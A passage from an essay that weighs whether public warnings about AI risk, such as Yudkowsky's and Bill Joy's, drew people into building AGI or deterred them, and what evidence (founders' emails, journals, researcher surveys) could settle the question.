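The reply also works better for one laboratory than for two. If DeepMind had been the only careful builder, with a comfortable lead, it might have been able to stay cautious. But OpenAI's founders set out to catch up with it, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough. In each case worried people added a competitor. Crediting Yudkowsky with the care taken at both laboratories Altman named therefore also means giving him some of the blame for the race between them.

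### The people who stayed away

Even if all four premises were true, they would concern only one man. Altman chose Yudkowsky because the laboratories existed and had become important, and we can't use a case chosen for its outcome to estimate how often warnings have that outcome. A fair test would have to include warnings like the computer scientist Bill Joy's. He published a widely read warning about intelligent machines in 2000, and he isn't usually credited with starting an AI company.

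An estimate of the warnings' effect would also have to include the people they put off. Suppose 1,000 talented students read Yudkowsky, and as a result ten go to work on AGI and thirty who would have done so choose another subject. The field then has twenty fewer people than it would have had without the warnings. But a historian of AI would probably never interview the thirty, who became mathematicians or doctors. Anyone who counted only the ten who joined the field would conclude that the warnings had helped it recruit.

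A few of those who turn away become publicly known, usually because they had already joined an AI company. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the companies were racing to build something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His departure made the news because he had worked there, but there would be no record of a student who read the same arguments and never applied.

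Zuckerberg dismissed the warnings, and his company was offering AI researchers more than a million dollars a year. So people who reject the warnings accelerate AI too, and we can't assume that someone who heard them and then built AI did so because of them.

### What evidence would help

Documents from the time would be the best evidence about the founders, because people write them before they know the outcome. The OpenAI emails are such documents, but the public collection is incomplete. It contains those that came out in the lawsuit and those the company published in 2024 while defending itself against Musk. Brockman's private journal also came out at the trial, according to KTVU. People are more likely to mention what they have been reading in a journal than in a business email, but nothing about Yudkowsky has been reported from it. No comparable collection of DeepMind's early correspondence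 is public, although Yudkowsky's part in that company is better established.

To test whether warnings generally speed up AI, researchers would need to survey people who could have worked on AGI, including those who chose other work. They could ask what each person had read, when they read it, and whether it attracted them or put them off. Most existing surveys ask people already in the field when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it will be. In one of them, the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out, but neither explanation would show who went on to build AI.

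In the closest thing to a direct test, an interviewer talked to 97 AI researchers about the risks of AI for up to an hour each in February and March 2022, and later looked at whether the conversations had lasting effects. This is a sensible way to study how a warning changes the plans of people who already work on AI, but it can't show how many people Yudkowsky's essays brought into the field or kept out.
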